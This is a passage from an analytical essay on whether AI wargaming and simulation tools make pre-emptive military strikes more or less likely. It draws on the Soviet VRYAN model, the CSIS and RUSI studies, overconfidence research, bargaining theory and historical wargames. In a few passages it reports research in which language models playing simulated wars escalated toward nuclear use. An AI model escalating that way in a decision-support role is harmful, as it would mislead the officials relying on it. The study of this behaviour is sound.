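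RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, uses a game with human players to explore the same problem in conventional crises where both people and machines make decisions. The players commanded autonomous systems, chose how much autonomy to give them, and used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. Wong and her colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. They call the study exploratory, and it draws on a single game. The escalation also came from machines acting quickly during a conflict, not from software comparing plans beforehand.

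The speed of planning tools matters mainly because it changes which options a leader has during a crisis. A staff that needs three weeks to write a plan for a large strike cannot offer one in a crisis that lasts ten days, but a staff that needs two days can. The leader then has to decide whether to order a strike that would otherwise not have been available. Besides the American programmes, a NATO targeting programme aims to cut the time from information to military decision by more than half, according to Abbas.

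Faster planning could also give leaders more time to think, if they used the days saved to question the plan. That is less likely when the target can be hit only briefly. Geist and Lohn describe attacks on mobile missile launchers in which the attacker would have just minutes to act before the launchers moved again. An attacker who sees such a chance feels pressure to take it. The defender, knowing this, may conclude that he has to use his missiles or lose them.

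### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union used a computer model to judge the danger of a surprise attack. The KGB, its main intelligence service, developed the model in the 1970s. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes it in detail. American officials declassified the review, with parts removed, in 2015.

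The KGB put the model into service in 1979. It held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The model calculated Soviet power as a single number, with American power fixed at 100. The model's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from an American first strike at 60, but would have preferred 70. By 1984 the number had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, received reports once a month.

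According to one passage of the review, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. The declassified version blacks out the words introducing this claim, so the public cannot tell who made it or how reliable that source was. The Advisory Board itself found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the model, or that the armed forces had tied it to their operational plans. The Board thought a computer index would have appealed to the top Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers, but said the model's influence on them was unclear.

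VRYAN estimated the danger of an American attack, which is q in the formula, and gave no success rate for a Soviet one. The estimate was indirect. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, and the model measured how close it was to doing so. More data could not correct that assumption if it was wrong. The case suggests that software can add to the pressure for a first strike by making its owner's position look worse than it is, even if it never exaggerates the chance of victory.

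The KGB also had its officers look for direct signs of an attack. This effort, usually called RYAN, began in May 1981. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, 2014) describes it using the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police, which took part. A catalogue from the mid-1980s lists 292 signs of preparation for war, many of them in and around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot. Other signs included stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle en masse. The KGB created 300 posts to transmit and evaluate the officers' reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described a vicious circle in which officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and the reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more.

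Mistaken beliefs about weapons made the Soviets more afraid. In late 1983 NATO began to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and the Soviets calculated that these would cut their warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, but the Advisory Board notes that it was 1,800 kilometres and that the missile could not have reached Moscow from its planned bases.

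That November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its officers practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw signs of unusual activity and did nothing. The board thought this was the right decision, though the officers had made it on instinct and without guidance. The Soviets had also been shortening the time their missile submarines on duty needed to launch, from four hours before 1980 to twenty minutes by some point between 1982 and 1985. This was a sensible precaution for a country that expected a surprise attack, but it would also have been useful to a country planning one, so defensive measures like this can make each side more afraid of the other.

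Sources still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In 1984, American intelligence analysts concluded in two estimates that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed their warnings as propaganda. The Advisory Board thought that these estimates were far too confident and that key Soviet leaders had really feared an attack. In March 1984, President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviets were afraid or only making propaganda. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes from its collection that both were true.

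The records in *Forecasting Nuclear War* give mixed evidence. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB when RYAN began and later led the country, said privately in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". In May 1983 his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the United States would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason, and that Canada, Britain, France and West Germany would also oppose a first strike. The formula omits this restraint by allies, which made an attack seem less likely. But Nate Jones, one of the three contributors, finds signs in the 1984 files that Soviet and East German intelligence chiefs worried about false warnings leading to pre-emptive action.

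Historians also disagree about how dangerous Able Archer was. Some regard it as the most dangerous moment of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others think the danger was much smaller. The Stasi files can't settle this, because they hardly mention the exercise and the East Germans began collecting RYAN information in earnest only in 1985.

Accounts of the KGB's computer are hard to reconcile. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study of the war scare, agrees with the Advisory Board that the KGB was using a computer program for its assessments by early 1981. But Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who analysed the Stasi files for *Forecasting Nuclear War*, found software problems that the two services apparently never solved and no sign that they had ranked or weighted the 292 indicators. His findings don't fit well with a model of 40,000 weighted elements. The two accounts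 may describe different systems, one measuring the balance of power and the other sorting reports from spies. If so, the spies' reports may never have reached the index, and it would be a mistake to imagine a single machine that calculated for the Politburo how close war was.

The outcome counts against a simple version of the warning. In 1984 the index was at 45, where a reading below 40 meant danger, and Soviet doctrine held that launching nuclear weapons first would give an overwhelming advantage, yet no attack followed. Schaefer and colleagues even think it plausible that RYAN increased Soviet anxiety and so helped push Mikhail Gorbachev towards disarmament. But as far as is publicly known, the index never fell below 40, so nobody knows what the Politburo would have done if it had.

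### Whether leaders need a number

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that simulations matter. On this view, leaders go to war because they fear losing power, want territory or believe that honour requires it, and they use analysis, such as a simulated success rate of 85%, to justify what they have already decided.

RYAN offers the sceptic some support. Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War* quotes Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, calling it "window dressing". Bakatin said it amounted to regular reports that some country was not planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Some East German officers thought their minister, Erich Mielke, used the programme mainly to expand his own power. The Advisory Board also considered whether one Kremlin faction had exaggerated the American threat to win a power struggle or to deflect blame for a poor economy.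 The board rejected this as the main explanation, but the possibility illustrates how an alarming assessment can serve a political purpose whether or not anyone believes it.

But a decision to strike usually involves more than one person. A president who wants to attack may have to persuade a doubtful defence minister, a general who could resign, and an ally whose airfields the plan requires. An estimate produced to justify her decision may convince them. It may also affect the timing, since a leader who wants a war for political reasons still has to choose between attacking this month and next year, and a high success rate now is a reason to attack this month.

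The political motive can also distort the estimate. Gallitelli recalls that in Vietnam, where the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead, American units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. A staff that knows its president wants to strike could likewise, without being ordered to, rerun a simulation with slightly weaker air defences or a looser definition of success until a plan passes 80%. Software that tests thousands of plans makes it much easier to find a favourable one. In that case the sceptic is right that politics came first, but the simulation still helped to remove the people who might have stopped the attack.

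## The view that AI wargaming would reduce miscalculation

A defence minister who doubts a plan can use the software that produced it to test how it might fail. She can double the number of enemy missile launchers or have the enemy fire back immediately. Supporters of AI wargaming expect such tests to prevent more bad decisions than the software causes, because leaders often misjudge wars and a hurried staff can test a plan against only a few enemy responses.

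If one in every 200 plausible enemy replies would defeat a plan, a staff that tries five at random has a 2.5% chance of finding such a reply, while a program that tries 1,000 has a 99.3% chance. Officers don't choose at random, and a good one may think of the fatal reply first. A program can try only the replies its model allows, so the Swedish prototype, in which enemy platoons follow fixed routes, would miss any reply that required a detour. But when the search does work, it tends to err towards caution, because choosing the most damaging of many simulated replies exaggerates the damage, just as choosing the best of many plans exaggerates the chance of success.

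Finding a flaw can also change the decision. In the earlier example, waiting became the better choice once the estimate fell from 85% to 60%.

### The argument from information

Theories of deterrence generally hold that restraint is harder when each side knows less about the other's strength and resolve. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that warnings about AI and accidental escalation often overlook this, and that algorithms should support deterrence if they reduce uncertainty. The paper also criticizes the warnings for resting on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games, which do not test them.

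CSIS ran its own test in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had second-strike forces. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, one that knew how capable Purple's military AI was and one that knew only that Purple had military AI. Purple followed a script that escalated over three rounds, ending with missile strikes on Green's own ports and airfields.

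The groups did not differ significantly in their first responses, in which parts of Purple's forces they attacked, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, the players who knew less about Purple's AI chose heavier conventional attacks, arguing that this was the best way to keep the crisis from growing.

CSIS treats the lack of difference in the early crisis as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. A sample of 29 players is weak support for that conclusion. Groups of about 15 can reveal only large differences, and people who have discussed a crisis in the same room do not choose independently. The one significant result is also fragile. The paper makes at least six statistical comparisons. If the players' knowledge had no effect, six independent comparisons would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result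 at the usual 5% level. CSIS also calls for more observations. Since no player had a wargaming tool, the experiment cannot show whether such tools improve judgement. Its support for the favourable view is a hint that leaders respond more mildly when they understand a rival's AI.

Leo Keay makes a more direct case for simulation in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. He uses large language models to simulate a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and a wider one in 2035 that includes Russia. He gives the models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has them weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the simulations hundreds of times under different conditions. He aims to map the ways a war might develop and does not claim to predict which one would occur.

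Decisive victories were rare in these simulations, which most often ended in stalemates, pauses, or bargaining amid severe damage. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the regional conventional war, well before their survival as states was in danger, and doing so did not reliably bring success. Keay thinks the worst strategic disasters come less from irrationality than from "overconfidence in simple models of how wars will unfold". A leader whose staff has described one quick victory might become more cautious after seeing several hundred simulated wars that mostly ended badly.

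The commentary doesn't give the frequency of each ending, so readers can't tell how rare the decisive victories were. Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear weapons would be used. That agreement is weaker support if the lessons he gave the model included some from the same exercises.

### How well officials judge uncertainty

How much a tool could help depends on how badly people do without one. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 estimates from 1,894 national security officials between 2015 and 2023. The officials were studying at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and at the NATO Defense College, and about three-quarters were serving officers. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's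 members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Those they gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time, compared with about 85% for volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of political forecasting. Even when officials were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

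Friedman also calculated each official's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% throughout. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

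They also tended to believe whatever statement the survey gave them. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. An officer whose commander asks only "Will this plan work?" may lean towards yes in the same way, and a program that searches for ways the plan could fail would help correct this.

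These were quick answers to a survey, mostly about facts, and no lives depended on them. Officials were even more overconfident in the 2,546 answers about future events, though those questions may have been harder. Many people also work on a military estimate before it is finished, and researchers disagree about whether that helps. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whom Friedman cites, examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. Friedman suggests that the analysts' organisation may have overcorrected their natural bias. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a modelling study of overconfidence in war, cites research suggesting that groups and states, if anything, exaggerate the biases of their members. If Friedman is right about the Canadian analysts, software may have less overconfidence to correct in a well-run staff than his survey suggests.

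A brief written warning also had some effect. Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a two-minute account of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of 643 officials who did not see it, and almost all of the improvement came from being less certain. Even these officials did worse than someone who always answered 50%, so a good tool could still help a lot. But anyone who proposes AI wargaming as a cure for overconfidence should compare it with such a warning as well as with doing nothing.

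### From overconfidence to attack

Overconfidence makes pre-emptive strikes more likely only if it makes people readier to attack. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues examined this link in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), an experiment with simulated conflicts. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, reports that the players tended to be overconfident, and that the more overconfident ones were more likely to attack because they were more likely to think they would win. The tendency was especially strong among men. If she is right about the reason, a tool that lowered players' estimates of their chances should also reduce attacks. But the result is a correlation, and some players may have been combative people who expected to win and also liked attacking, in which case lowering their estimates would change fewer decisions.

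McDermott's 2026 article, a review of earlier research, describes two other biases that simulation could affect. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, which also leads people to expect lower costs and more success. In some experiments people made this mistake only about their own projects, apparently because they judged those by their plans and ignored how similar tasks had gone before. McDermott's military example is Vladimir Putin, who she says expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to be over in three days. One remedy is to break a task into its parts. A detailed campaign simulation forces planners to do this because, for example, someone has to enter how much fuel each column carries, and the simulated tanks stop when they run out of it.

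People show the illusion of validity when they trust a prediction too much because the data behind it make a coherent story. McDermott cites an experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, in which people thought a nuclear war that grew out of a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. The first cannot be more likely, because it is one form of the second. A simulated war is a detailed story, with a map and a time for every missile launch, so it could make this illusion worse. Showing a leader 50 runs that end differently would help counter the illusion, while replaying the most successful run would probably strengthen it.

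McDermott is sceptical of AI in nuclear decisions. She argues that it replicates human errors at scale and so would not improve the decisions handed to it. But she thinks it could be useful for simulations in which leaders and advisers practise making decisions before a crisis.

A tool must also be used on the question that leaders are getting wrong. Friedman gives the example of the Bush administration, which invaded Iraq in 2003 on the intuitive assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards. A perfect simulation of the march on Baghdad would have predicted a quick victory without testing that assumption.

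### Mutual optimism

The favourable view can also draw on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973), which traced many wars to what scholars call mutual optimism, where rival governments each expect to do well by fighting. Such governments might settle instead if simulations gave them both the same sober forecast.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out when a settlement is possible, using the example of two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20). Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, so many deals are possible.

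This changes when the players disagree about their chances. Let the whole stake be worth 1, let pA and pB be each side's own estimate of its chance of winning, and let cA and cB be the costs each expects from war, as shares of the stake. Side A will refuse any share smaller than pA − cA, because it expects to do better by fighting, and B will refuse anything smaller than pB − cB. They can both be satisfied only if these two minimum shares add up to no more than the whole stake:

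pA + pB ≤ 1 + cA + cB.

If each side expects costs of 0.1, the two estimates can add up to at most 1.2.

| A's estimate | B's estimate | Sum | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Possible settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | A gets 50 to 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | An even split only |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | None |

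In the first row, the two sides together demand 110% of the stake, so they cannot agree. If better simulations bring the estimates down to 0.6 and 0.5, any split that gives A between 50 and 60% satisfies both. In the third row, only A has corrected its estimate, and one settlement becomes possible. This is encouraging for supporters of AI wargaming, because a government could reduce the danger with a better tool even if its rival never bought one.

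The last row is less encouraging. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 80%, but its staff had estimated 70%. An accurate tool raises A's estimate while B still believes its own chance is 60%, so the two sides move further from a deal. The formula requires the estimates to be compatible. Two governments using the same mistaken simulation could therefore settle peacefully, while a government that alone learns the truth may demand more than its rival will give.

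Small errors need not prevent a settlement. If two governments overrated their chances by as much as Friedman's officials overrated the paired statements, their estimates would add up to 1.1. If each side expected war costs of 0.1, a deal would still be possible because the limit would be 1.2. But simulations can also change the expected costs. If a plan for a quick victory leads each side to expect costs of only 0.04, the limit falls to 1.08 and no deal is possible with the same estimates.

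### Secret tools and private information

Suppose that A's estimate is 0.6 and B's is 0.5, so that a settlement is possible. A has secretly developed a jammer that blinds B's radars, and B has secretly built decoys that would draw off A's missiles. Each side includes its own invention in its simulation but doesn't know about the other's. A's estimate rises to 0.75 and B's to 0.65. The estimates now add up to 1.4, and no settlement satisfies both sides, even though neither program has a bug. A simulation that included both secrets might give A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, but nobody can run it.

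Fearon argues that when both sides are optimistic, rational governments should recognise that at least one is wrong, because there can be only one true probability that A will win. Both should also know that some deal would be better than fighting. If A learned that B was confident, it should suspect that B had something like the decoys. But B has a reason to claim confidence even when it has none, since a side that seems strong can demand more. B could prove its claim by revealing the decoys, but A would then learn to recognise them. Showing A the results of a simulation would prove little, because B's staff could have chosen the assumptions to produce them.

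CSIS recommends that governments start talking about military algorithms before a crisis. It suggests, for example, that American and Chinese officials discuss how automation in their forces could affect escalation over Taiwan. Such talks might reduce the uncertainty that seemed to make some of its wargame players more aggressive. They would help less with the jammer and the decoys, which are valuable only while they remain secret.

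The most promising reply is that a government can become less optimistic without learning its rival's secrets. A's staff can tell the software to assume that B has an unknown weapon as useful as A's jammer, and to look for ways B could use it to defeat the plan. If this brought A's estimate back from 0.75 to 0.6, and the same exercise brought B's back to 0.5, a settlement would again be possible without either side revealing anything. The Pentagon's Thunderforge prototype, in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a war plan, could support such work. The staff would still have to decide how strong to make the imaginary weapon, and the software has no data to work that out.

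McDermott recommends giving a human adviser a similar role, as a devil's advocate who argues against the group's preferred course. She warns that such advisers often give way for fear of being shut out, or find that the group bypasses them. In 1980 President Carter grew frustrated with Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, who opposed a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran, and held the decisive meetings when Vance was away. A program has no career to protect and can keep producing objections, but it cannot resign in protest, as Vance did, and a president who dislikes its objections can keep them out of a meeting even more easily than he could exclude an adviser.

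## The view that simulated wars are not forecasts

Many specialists who design wargames reject the assumption that a simulated war can forecast a real one. This assumption underlies both the fear among critics of AI wargaming that leaders will believe an inflated success rate and the hope among supporters that more simulation will correct it. In the specialists' view, a minister who hears that an attack succeeded in "85% of runs" is wrong to treat the figure like a weather forecast, even if her staff calculated it honestly.

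### What a game is evidence of

Nuclear-armed states have never fought each other with nuclear weapons, so strategists have no such wars to study. Panda and Reddie see wargames as a way to gather evidence about people instead. A game shows which intelligence reports an official discounts under pressure, or whether being in a team makes her more or less aggressive. Panda and Reddie argue that treating such a game as a search for the best strategy is a category error. If language models replace the human players, even a thousand games provide data about the models and very little about the humans who would decide whether to fight a real war.

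Proponents of this view expect models to escalate, as they did in Payne's experiment, because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts don't reach the training data. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals set by the game cause the escalation instead, but they agree that running one model a thousand times only measures its bias more precisely.

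The same idea applies to judging a game. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance*, a 2024 concept paper, proposes asking whether the players' decisions reflect their understanding of the situation rather than whether the decisions worked, since a dice roll may have determined the outcome. By this standard, a game that ends in a Chinese victory over Taiwan can be excellent without making such a victory more likely.

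The category error is clearest in games where software has replaced human players. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that a fully automated game is, strictly speaking, only a simulated wargame, but values automation because playing a game many times reveals a wider range of outcomes. The objection is weaker against a campaign simulation, which never had players, so anyone who wants to dismiss the 85% figure also needs an argument about how well campaign simulations work.

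In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the US Naval War College's wargaming department, compare two ways of deciding whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile salvo. A human umpire can explain the ruling, and the others in the room can dispute it. People often accept a computer model's ruling without question, although the assumptions behind it may be deep in the code. A simulation of a large campaign needs an assumption about how each enemy ship, aircraft and battery would behave in almost any encounter, and errors compound over several days of simulated combat, which creates what the three call an "illusion of precision".

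If a forecast depends on 20 independent assumptions, each with a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 54%. The forecast might still be close, because some wrong assumptions would hardly matter and others would cancel out. But a reader who checked any one of the 20 would probably find it sound, and might then trust the forecast too much.

Compton and colleagues do use models for narrower jobs. Before a game, experts at their college agree on tables of odds for common encounters, such as a submarine against mines, and simulations can contribute to these tables. They also think software is good at working out which sensors can detect which ships, because that is mostly physics. So they disagree with supporters of simulation partly about where, between radar detection and the outcome of a war, prediction stops working.

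### Useful games that predicted nothing

The specialists' favourite example is the series of games the Naval War College held between the world wars, played with model ships on a floor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet against Japan, later told the college that players had fought the war there in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. He was praising the range of the games, which had made many possibilities familiar to future commanders without establishing which would happen.

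The wargames also helped change the Navy's plan to rush a fleet across the Pacific to defend Manila, according to the Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*. By the mid-1930s, the Navy had moved to a more cautious strategy. The change was slow, partly because policymakers with a stake in the old plan resisted it.

A game may also have little or no effect on decisions. In 1964, senior American officials played two games about Vietnam that raised serious doubts about whether bombing would make North Vietnam give in. According to a Hoover Institution discussion of wargaming, briefings on the games went as high as the Secretary of Defense but had very little influence on what President Johnson decided. This is awkward both for supporters, who expect sobering simulations to restrain leaders, and for critics, who expect leaders to follow whatever a simulation suggests.

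A leader still has to judge the odds. If her staff tells her that the 85% isn't a forecast but offers no alternative, she will rely on her own impression or theirs, and Friedman's survey gives little reason to trust either. The specialists' advice helps only if simulated forecasts are about as bad as unaided ones, or if people trust the simulated ones too much. Four well-known cases offer some evidence.

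### Midway, 1942

In early May 1942 the Japanese navy rehearsed its coming operations in a tabletop game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The best-known account is a postwar history of the Battle of Midway by two naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. During the simulated attack on Midway, American aircraft based on the island bombed the Japanese carriers. Okumiya, one of the umpires, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who presided, cut the hits to three, which sank only *Kaga* and slightly damaged *Akagi*. *Kaga* then returned for the next part of the game, an invasion of New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

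The details of the game do not fit well with its usual moral, that the Japanese changed a correct prediction because they disliked it. Aircraft from Midway attacked the carriers repeatedly on 4 June and scored no hits, so Ugaki's ruling of three hits was closer to the truth than Okumiya's nine. American carrier aircraft dropped the bombs that sank the carriers. Restoring *Kaga* for a separate operation is also normal practice in training, because it lets players rehearse the next problem with the full fleet. The story comes largely from Okumiya, the umpire whom Ugaki overruled.

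The more serious error was assuming that the American carriers would arrive only after the attack on Midway had drawn them out. Ugaki himself asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared while its aircraft were away, and according to Fuchida and Okumiya he got a vague answer. The game had produced a useful question, as specialists say a game should, but nobody in the navy followed it up with a proper plan. Japan's decision to attack did not depend on the game, because Admiral Yamamoto had already won approval for the operation in April.

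### Millennium Challenge, 2002

Sixty years later the US military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with live forces. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a country in the Persian Gulf. After receiving an American ultimatum, he concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception, then fired a mass of missiles at the fleet while small boats swarmed it. He sank an aircraft carrier and other ships, 16 in all by most accounts and 19 by others.

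The controllers restored the fleet and continued. They later told Van Riper to switch on air-defence radars so that American aircraft could destroy them, and he gave up his command in protest. The organisers pointed out that the exercise couldn't end after a few days because thousands of live troops were waiting to test other things. Defenders of the exercise have argued that its artificial constraints put the fleet closer to shore than a navy would choose in wartime. Both points are reasonable, and the second suggests that the sinking was not a reliable forecast either. But the command acknowledged in its final report that the controllers had restricted the enemy's play until the ending was scripted, so the American success was no evidence that the concepts being tested would beat an opponent who could act freely.

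The case also bears on first strikes because Van Riper acted out the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Planners who treated the enemy as passive would not have seen his attack coming. As a human player, he contributed what the specialists value most, but the restart removed its effect on the result.

### The Gulf War, 1991

Before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, several analysts published casualty forecasts. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, used a mathematical model of ground combat to estimate roughly 3,000 to 16,000 American casualties, including about 1,000 to 4,000 deaths. Enemy action killed 148 Americans and wounded 467. Epstein's casualty forecast was therefore about five to 26 times the actual total of 615. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, came closer with a campaign analysis that compared the two armies' skill and equipment.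 He predicted fewer than 1,000 American deaths and a victory within a week.

Analysts still dispute why the losses were so low. Many credited air power and precision weapons. Stephen Biddle, in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), argued that advanced weapons were so effective because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as piling sand around their tanks, which marked their positions without stopping a shell. He supported this with new simulations of the tank battle of 73 Easting, in which American losses rose sharply when he corrected those mistakes. Simulation explained the result afterwards better than it had forecast it, partly because Biddle by then knew which mistakes to include.

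Forecasts of the Gulf War overestimated the attacker's losses without any tampering. The models predicted the winner correctly, but those that relied on loss rates from earlier wars had trouble representing an opponent so much less skilled than the attacker. The pessimistic forecasts did not prevent the war, which Congress authorised in January 1991, by 52 votes to 47 in the Senate.

### Ukraine, 2022

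In early February 2022, according to press reports, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, privately told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale Russian invasion. He reportedly estimated that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers would die. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), who studied captured Russian orders for RUSI, found that Russia had also planned for a quick victory, intending to take over Ukraine in ten days and be ready to annex it by August. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the area about six weeks after the invasion began.

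Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, in a 2024 review for CSIS, blame the Western error on analysts who focused on Russia's modernised equipment and paid too little attention to Ukraine's willingness and ability to fight. Milley's reported "could" also allowed for other outcomes, and one surprise cannot show that a probability was wrong. It is not publicly known whether a computer simulation produced the 72-hour figure or the Russian timetable. The case is good evidence that experienced people can badly misjudge a war, but it helps the specialists less than it may seem, because it is as much a reason to want better simulations as to distrust existing ones.

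### Bad models and bad owners

The errors ran in both directions. Russia expected an easy victory and Japan expected the American carriers to be elsewhere, while the published models of 1991 predicted losses several times higher than the victors suffered. In Millennium Challenge, the first result was bad for the American side and the official one was good. People remember these cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how often forecasts fail or whether the failures usually favour attack. They are, however, evidence against assuming that simulations always make attack look better than it is.

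These cases also involve different faults. In 1991, a more realistic picture of the Iraqi army would have helped. In Millennium Challenge, a perfect simulation would have made no difference, because the organisers had already decided how the exercise would end. Ugaki's ruling was also interference, though it may have improved the estimate. Validation, which checks a model against evidence, can find a bad assumption about enemy tanks but can't prevent an admiral from overriding the result.

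AI could make interference in wargames harder to notice. Ugaki overruled his umpire openly, and Van Riper complained to the press. By contrast, staff could quietly rerun a simulation with weaker enemy air defences without having to argue with anyone. WarMatrix's event log would help if it also recorded who changed the assumptions.

### RAND's two Cold War games

Another historical claim is that computers have used nuclear weapons in wargames more readily than people have. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, cites a 2021 study as finding that heavily automated wargames more often led to nuclear use. The study is presumably Emery (2021), *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, which compares two games that RAND researchers invented in the mid-1950s, but people made the moves in both.

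RAND's mathematicians built the first of these games. Their players jointly managed 19 countries with simple five-commodity economies, and could see one another's boards. The rules set in advance that a hydrogen-bomb attack would destroy 30 to 60% of a country's capital and 15 to 40% of its population. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted the outcome to help predict the consequences of American strategy, and described the human player as something like an analogue computer. The players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game the American and Soviet sides opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries.

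The social scientists thought this absurd and made their own game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each country could try anything its government might plausibly do. They submitted their moves in secret to referees, who sometimes leaked them, and a separate group representing "nature" added events such as famines and the deaths of leaders. No player used a nuclear weapon. One participant recalled that colleagues who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Herbert Goldhamer, who drafted the design, did not intend the game as a quick test of strategies.

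Emery argues that realism made the second group feel responsible for their actions, while percentages let the first group forget what the bombs would do. He acknowledges that the records leave the mathematicians' motives uncertain. The two games also had different players, rules and information, any of which could explain the result, and each was played only a few times. Emery also cites as support the political scientist Reid Pauly's study of 26 games played between 1958 and 1972, in which players used nuclear weapons only twice. The study is good evidence that people show restraint in immersive games, but it does not compare them with computers.

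The RAND story therefore offers modest support for a narrower worry about programs that rank strike plans. Such a program partly resembles the mathematicians' game, in that deaths appear as percentages and nobody taking part feels responsible for them. If Emery is right, a leader who only reads the results will miss the experience that made the social scientists cautious.

### Ivan and Sam

Software replaced human players in wargames at RAND in the 1980s. The Defense Department thought its analysis of nuclear strategy was too often shallow, and in 1979 it asked for new ideas. The result was the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS). *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) explains that human games were slow, covered one scenario at a time and were impossible to repeat exactly. The RSAS kept the structure of a game but let programs make some or all of the decisions.

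A program called Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, and another called Blue Agent made them for the United States. Scenario Agent represented other countries and decided, for example, whether an ally would let a superpower use its bases. Force Agent kept track of the armed forces and calculated the results of combat. Before choosing a war plan, Red or Blue could run a smaller game inside the main one to estimate how the other side would respond. Red's model of Blue in that smaller game might be wrong, and its intelligence might arrive late, so the system could represent a war that began from a misjudgement.

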